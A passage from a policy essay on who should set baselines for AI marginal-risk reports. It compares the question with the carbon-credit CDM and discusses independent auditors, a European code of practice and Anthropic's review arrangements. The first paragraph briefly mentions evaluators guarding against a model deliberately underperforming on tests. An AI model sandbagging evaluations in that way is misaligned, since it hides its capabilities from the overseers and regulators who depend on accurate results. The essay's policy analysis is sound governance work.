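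Each of these has drawbacks. Many of the best models of 2023 were closed, so their developers would have to keep them running or deposit copies, which somebody could steal. Secret test questions are harder to train for, but outside researchers can't check whether they are any good. The developer also keeps control of the new model. The European code addresses part of this by requiring evaluators to minimise the risk that a model underperforms on purpose, and by requiring companies to report results both with safeguards and with the model's full capabilities brought out.

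The code also requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in it from acting as reviewers, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for income. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It firmly commits to a full outside review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when the Trust asks for one.

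A regulator could go further by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. An auditor could then reject a report without losing a customer. It would be hard to find enough qualified people, many of whom work for the developers. The code already lets a company go ahead without suitable evaluators if it searched early, couldn't find any, and takes the extra uncertainty into account.

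Independent auditors would help most with facts, such as whether filters were running or who took part in an experiment. They couldn't observe a world without AI, just as CDM auditors couldn't observe India without carbon credits. That is a good reason for the regulator to set the baseline before the audit, so the auditor only has to check whether the developer used it correctly.

### The case for leaving baselines to developers

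Developers know their own models best, and a baseline that suits a chatbot may not suit a model that designs proteins. Developers can also change their methods within weeks, while the CDM took more than seven years to replace its interim rules for standardized baselines. The most capable AI models change several times a year. If a regulator chose a bad baseline, every company would have to use it, whereas companies that use different baselines may at least discover which ones work.

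Anthropic makes a related argument for flexibility in its policy. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe but doesn't prescribe the method. It accepts that companies may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

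The need for flexibility is a good reason not to fix every detail in law, but it does less to justify letting each developer choose the only baseline that readers see, since the developer knows the result before it publishes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use. This would be an easy first step, although a clearly labelled baseline can still be too high.

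A compromise would be to require the reference baseline and let AI developers publish a second figure of their own. Under the CDM's voluntary standardized baselines, project developers could pick whichever baseline gave them more credits, whereas an AI developer that preferred its own baseline would have to report both figures. For example, the developer of Model 2 would report that the model exceeded the official baseline by 0.8 points. It could add that the excess was only 0.3 points under its own assumptions, but it would then have to explain the 0.5-point difference.
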